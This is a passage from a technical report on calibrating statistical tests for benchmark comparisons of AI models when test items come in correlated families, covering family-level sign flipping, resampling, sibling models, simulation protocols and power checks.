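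Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models on 400 questions and repeated this 2,000 times. With a Bonferroni correction, 4.2% of the datasets produced at least one false positive. Without a correction, 19.2% did, but this excess came from making six comparisons at once, not from related items.

These simulations confirm that shared difficulty alone does little harm to a paired test. They can't reveal the effect of families because no model has a family-wide advantage.

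The largest study of this kind, *Statistical Significance Testing in Information Retrieval* (Urbano, Lima and Hanjalic, 2019), is about search engines. The items are topics, or subjects a user might search for, and researchers score two search systems on the same topics. Urbano and colleagues made null data in four steps.

1. Fit a distribution to each system's scores in real search-engine competitions.
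2. Fit a copula, a function that describes how strongly the two systems' scores go together on a topic.
3. Give both systems the same score distribution, but keep the copula.
4. Draw scores for 25, 50 or 100 new topics and run the tests.

They repeated the simulation about 1.7 million times for each combination of scoring measure and number of topics. With 50 topics, the t-test and the sign-flip test both had false positive rates of 5%. A bootstrap test had a rate of 5.9%. The Wilcoxon test and the sign test gave too many false positives, and their rates rose with more topics.

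The copula preserved the dependence between systems on the same topic, but Urbano and colleagues drew every new topic independently. Their study is strong evidence that the sign-flip test works on realistic scores when topics are unrelated. If a benchmark had ten topics about each of five subjects, the simulation would also need a step in which each system gains or loses an advantage on a whole subject.

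### Flipping whole families in real data

An analyst with one real comparison can make null data that keep the dependence within families.

1. Subtract the overall mean difference from every paired difference.
2. Toss a coin for each family, and on tails reverse the signs of all its differences.
3. Run the item-level test on the result.
4. Repeat many times and count the significant results.

If one model won two questions on the same passage, either that model or the other wins both after the flips. The method doesn't require estimating the correlation or assuming its form.

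There is a shortcut. The item-level test uses only the sizes of the differences to build its reference distribution, and reversing signs doesn't change sizes. The reference distribution is therefore the same for every null dataset, and the analyst can calculate it once. The false positive rate is simply the share of family-flipped means that fall outside the middle 95% of the item-flipped means. The ratio of the two variances estimates the design effect:

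D̂ = Σ S_g² / Σ dᵢ²,

where S_g is the total of the centred differences in family g, and the dᵢ are also centred.

Subtracting the mean first matters when families are large. If model A leads by two points everywhere and the analyst doesn't subtract this lead, the flips put A ahead by two points in some families and B ahead by two points in the others, which resembles a model-by-family effect. With ten items per family and a variance of 0.25, this adds only 0.014 to the design effect. With 859 items per family, as on MMLU-Pro, it would raise the design effect from 1 to about 2.4, and the false positive rate in the check would be about 20% even if the items were independent.

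The estimate also depends on the family totals in the one benchmark used, and more random flips do not reduce the resulting uncertainty. With 100 families and normally distributed totals, D̂ has a standard error of about 14% of its value. If the true design effect is 1.9, D̂ will often fall between 1.6 and 2.2, which corresponds to false positive rates of about 12% to 18%. With 14 families, the standard error is about 38%.

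A useful control is to assign the items to random groups of the same sizes as the original groups, as Kotawala did on MMLU-Pro, and recalculate D̂. Repeating this many times shows how far D̂ differs from 1 when the grouping is meaningless.

Null data made by randomly flipping the signs of whole families can't be used to check the whole-family flip test, just as item-flipped data can't be used to check the item-level test. The flipping makes the data meet the test's assumptions, so the test would pass even if the real family totals were badly skewed or several passages came from the same book.

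### Resampling families from a centred pool

An analyst can preserve the skew in family totals by resampling families without flipping their signs. This requires both models' results on a pool of items with many more families than an ordinary benchmark has.

1. Subtract the pool's mean difference from every difference, so that the pool's mean is exactly zero.
2. Draw families at random with replacement, and keep all the items in each.
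3. Run both the item-level and the whole-family test on the drawn families.
4. Repeat many times.

If one model wins most passages narrowly and loses a few heavily, the null data keep that pattern, so the whole-family test can fail this check.

Suitable data exist, but a benchmark with many items may have few families. *Rank Confidence Sequences* uses item-level results for 395 models on six benchmarks, which allow 77,815 pairwise comparisons per benchmark. The largest benchmark, MMLU, has 14,042 questions but only 57 subjects. Reading benchmarks such as RACE-H and DROP have far more families and would work better if researchers published results for each question.

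The analyst needs to draw families with replacement, because drawing them without replacement can hide the failure. If the analyst draws half of the pool's families without replacement, the variance of the mean is half what it would be for fresh families. A design effect of 1.9 then acts like 0.95, and item-level flipping gives about 4.4% false positives. Drawing single items would also hide the failure, because it breaks up the families.

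The pool is itself a sample and may lack some kinds of passage, which then can't appear in the null data. Resampling also treats the families as independent, so the null data would lack the dependence between passages from the same book unless the analyst drew whole books.

Real data don't provide a false positive rate without the centring step. Urbano and colleagues describe earlier studies that split 50 search topics into two sets of 25 and counted how often the sets led to conflicting conclusions. A conflict does not show that either conclusion was a false positive, because nobody knew whether the two systems truly differed.

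### Training sibling models

Developers can also train two models that differ although neither is expected to do better overall. They train two copies of the same base model on the same data with different random seeds, then test both on the benchmark. The copies may learn slightly different things, so one may do better on a whole family of items. To make the copies differ more, developers could add errors to each copy's training labels independently but at the same rate, as Zeng and colleagues did for predictive models.

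Kaplan trained a few sibling models for a study of harmful medical advice. Two versions of Qwen3.5-9B, trained with different seeds on data that were 75% harmful, gave the aligned answer about self-interest 1.2 and 2.3 points less often than a version trained only on correct advice. For another pair, trained on entirely harmful data, the drops were 12.1 and 12.4 points. The results within each pair agreed within their intervals, as did those for a pair based on Llama 3.1 8B. The seed mattered little in these three pairs, but three are far too few to estimate a false positive rate.

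A proper calibration would need hundreds of independent pairs, which is expensive. Reusing siblings helps less than it seems to, because pairs that share a model are not independent. Twenty siblings make 190 pairs, but at most ten pairs can be formed without using a model twice.

Siblings are also equal only in expectation, so a test on a large enough benchmark may detect a real difference between two trained models. Running both the item-level and whole-family tests helps to separate this cause of rejections from dependence within families. If item-level flipping rejects 15% of the time and whole-family flipping rejects 5%, dependence within families is the likely reason for the extra rejections. If both reject 15% of the time, the siblings probably differ in overall ability, or the families themselves are related.

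Good results on two training runs from one checkpoint are weak evidence that the test works for models from different companies. In Wang's data, two such training runs had a within-family correlation of at most about 0.03 with one run per item. Models from different companies can differ much more in their strengths.

### Simulating a model-by-family effect

An analyst can simulate any number of independent null datasets, with any number of families and any correlation. They first fit real results with a regression that has random effects for each item, each family and each combination of model and family. They then set the average difference between the models to zero, draw new families and items from the fitted distributions, generate right and wrong answers, and run the tests.

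The simulator in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) could be adapted to test for this failure. It first draws the characteristics of each item and then several responses to it. A number ε sets how far one model's responses depart from those of an ideal model, so ε = 0 gives null data. To simulate families of correlated items, it would need an earlier stage that draws each model's advantage on each family.

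A simulation that leaves out that advantage can't reveal the failure. Item-level flipping would work correctly on data simulated from Mandujano Reyes's regression, which omits the advantage. The same happens if the regression includes it but the software estimates its variance as zero.

The correlation in the tested data may also differ from the one the analyst entered. Simulations of right-or-wrong answers usually add the family effect on an underlying scale and then convert the result into a probability. Mandujano Reyes warns that the resulting scores are less correlated than the underlying values. In one of Ali's simulations, an underlying correlation of 0.05 became about 0.025. The analyst should therefore measure ρ on the simulated paired differences.

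The main weakness of these simulations is that the analyst chooses how strongly the items are correlated. A simulation with ρ = 0.1 shows the test's false positive rate at that correlation, but not whether a real benchmark has it. Urbano and colleagues note that even a model fitted to real scores describes hypothetical systems that behave similarly to the real ones.

### A calibration protocol and its predicted results

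The following protocol uses the simplest simulation with a model-by-family effect. The analyst can use another kind of null data by replacing the lines that create `d`.

```
F = 100 families, m = 10 items in each, rho = 0.1
R = 2000 null datasets, K = 999 random flips per test

repeat R times:
    for each family g:
        draw b from Normal(mean 0, variance rho)
        for each item i in family g:
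            draw e from Normal(mean 0, variance 1 - rho)
            d[i] = b + e
    p_item   = signflip_test(d, one sign per item,   K)
    p_family = signflip_test(d, one sign per family, K)
    save p_item and p_family

for each list of p-values:
    rate  = share of p-values at or below 0.05
    error = sqrt(rate * (1 - rate) / R)
    report rate, error and a histogram of the p-values
```

Setting `rho` to zero imitates comparing a model with itself. The table gives the expected number of significant results among 2,000 null datasets, calculated rather than simulated.

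| Null data | One sign per item | One sign per family |
|---|---|---|
| Model-by-family effect, ρ = 0.1 | about 310 | about 100 |
| Model compared with itself | about 100 | about 100 |
| ρ = 0.1, but with random sign flips on each item before the test | about 100 | about 100 |
| ρ = 0.1, but with items assigned to the wrong families at random | about 310 | about 305 |

The expected count of 310 false positives comes from the design effect of 1.9, which gives a false positive rate of 15.5%. In 95% of such simulations, the count should fall between about 280 and 340. If the true rate is 5%, the count should fall between about 80 and 120. An analyst who used only the second or third kind of null data would conclude that item-level flipping works.

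The last row shows that the groups must match the true families. Random groups of ten items rarely contain two items from the same family, so flipping the signs in each group together preserves almost none of the dependence.

Some of these counts would be lower if items were scored only as right or wrong, because the p-values could then take fewer distinct values. For example, when two equal models disagree on exactly 200 items, the item-level test rejects about 4% of the time, or about 80 times in 2,000.

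### How many null datasets are enough?

A simulated false positive rate is uncertain because it comes from a finite number of trials. *Chapter 9 Performance criteria*, from an online guide to simulation studies, calls this uncertainty the Monte Carlo standard error. For a rejection rate p and R independent datasets, it is √(p(1 − p)/R). At a true rate of 5%, this is about 2.2 percentage points with 100 datasets, 1.5 with 200 and 0.5 with 2,000.

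Two thousand datasets are more than enough to distinguish a false positive rate of 15.5% from one of 5%, but distinguishing 6% from 5% with 80% power would take about 3,900. Smaller checks are much less precise. Li and Ni's 7.0% rate on MMLU came from 14 of 200 datasets, which is compatible with a true rate between about 4% and 11%. With only 40 independent comparisons, a test with a true false positive rate of 10% would give two or fewer false positives, an observed rate of 5% or less, about 22% of the time.

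*Measurement Under Selection* (2026), a paper on finding the kinds of question that a model fails unusually often, shuffled a model's errors among questions 50,000 times. On the LongBench v2 benchmark, this exposed a fault in the method. One setting produced at least one false discovery in 22.6% of the shuffled datasets, and a stricter setting reduced this to 9.8%. But shuffling also separates errors that related questions share, so it can't show how much such dependence would raise these percentages.

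The number of datasets matters more than the number of sign flips in each test. Urbano and colleagues used a million flips per test because they calculated p as a simple proportion and wanted precision at very strict significance levels. With the added 1 in the formula, 999 flips are enough to keep a valid test's false positive rate at 5%.

The formula for the Monte Carlo error assumes that the null datasets are independent. Li and Ni's 9,600 self-comparisons came from only 48 combinations of model and benchmark, and those within each combination split the same 16 configurations in different ways. Treating all 9,600 as independent would give the 3.6% a standard error of about 0.2 points, which is much too small. Overlapping groups of volunteers caused a similar problem in the resting-scan studies.

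Avoiding overlap may leave too few datasets. The 1,045 passages of RACE-H make only ten separate sets of 100, and ten datasets would estimate a 5% false positive rate with a standard error of about 7 percentage points. An analyst with one pool has to accept overlapping samples but can repeat the simulation for several unrelated pairs of models to see how much the rate varies.

### The whole range of p-values

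Checking a test only at the 5% level can miss how badly it performs at stricter levels. When there is no true difference, a valid test with continuous data gives p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Urbano and colleagues therefore plotted the actual false positive rate against every nominal level from 0.1% to 10%. The table gives the calculated rates for item-level flipping with ten items per family and ρ = 0.1.

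| Nominal level | Predicted false positive rate | Times too high |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 2.3 |
| 5% | 15.5% | 3.1 |
| 1% | 6.2% | 6.2 |
| 0.1% | 1.7% | 17 |

Strict significance levels matter on leaderboards that compare many models. If nine models were all equal, a valid test at the Bonferroni threshold of about 0.0014 would average 0.05 false positives among the 36 pairs, while item-level flipping would average about 0.73. Simulations at such levels need at least 9,999 flips per test, because 999 flips cannot give a p-value below 0.001.

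The shape of the histogram can also help identify a fault. Too many p-values near 0 suggest positive dependence within families. Too few near 0 and too many near 1 suggest that the test is conservative, which happens when differences within a family tend to cancel.

### Checking that the test can find a real difference

A test that never rejects passes every check on null data. Whole-family flipping with five families is an example, since its p-value can't fall to 5%. The analyst should therefore also run the test on data with a known difference.

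This takes one extra line of simulation code, to add the same lead to every paired difference. Suppose the differences have a standard deviation of 0.5. With 100 families of ten items and ρ = 0.1, the standard error of the mean is about 2.2 percentage points. Under whole-family flipping, a lead of 2.8 standard errors, or about 6.1 points, should be significant in about 80% of datasets, or 1,600 out of 2,000. If the items were independent, a lead of about 4.4 points would be enough to reach the same 80%. These figures are also calculated predictions. Item-level flipping would detect the 6.1-point lead about 92% of the time, but part of that apparent advantage comes from a threshold that is too low.

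Real models can also provide a known difference. Kaplan trained a model on entirely harmful medical advice and confirmed that the method detected the change. The model gave the aligned answer about self-interest 12 points less often than the version trained on correct advice (95% interval: 8 to 17 points). For comparisons with little or no change, Kaplan calculated the smallest change that the method would detect 80% of the time. This was about 3 points for the model that reasoned before answering and between 6.5 and 11 points for models that did not. Detecting a 5-point change in those models would take 50 to 140 questions, and more paraphrases of the same 30 questions would not substitute for new ones.

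The power check should also record which model the test favours. Urbano and colleagues found that the t-test was significant in 9.5% of comparisons with 50 topics and a true lead of 0.01 on a common measure of search quality. About 7% of those significant results favoured the worse system.
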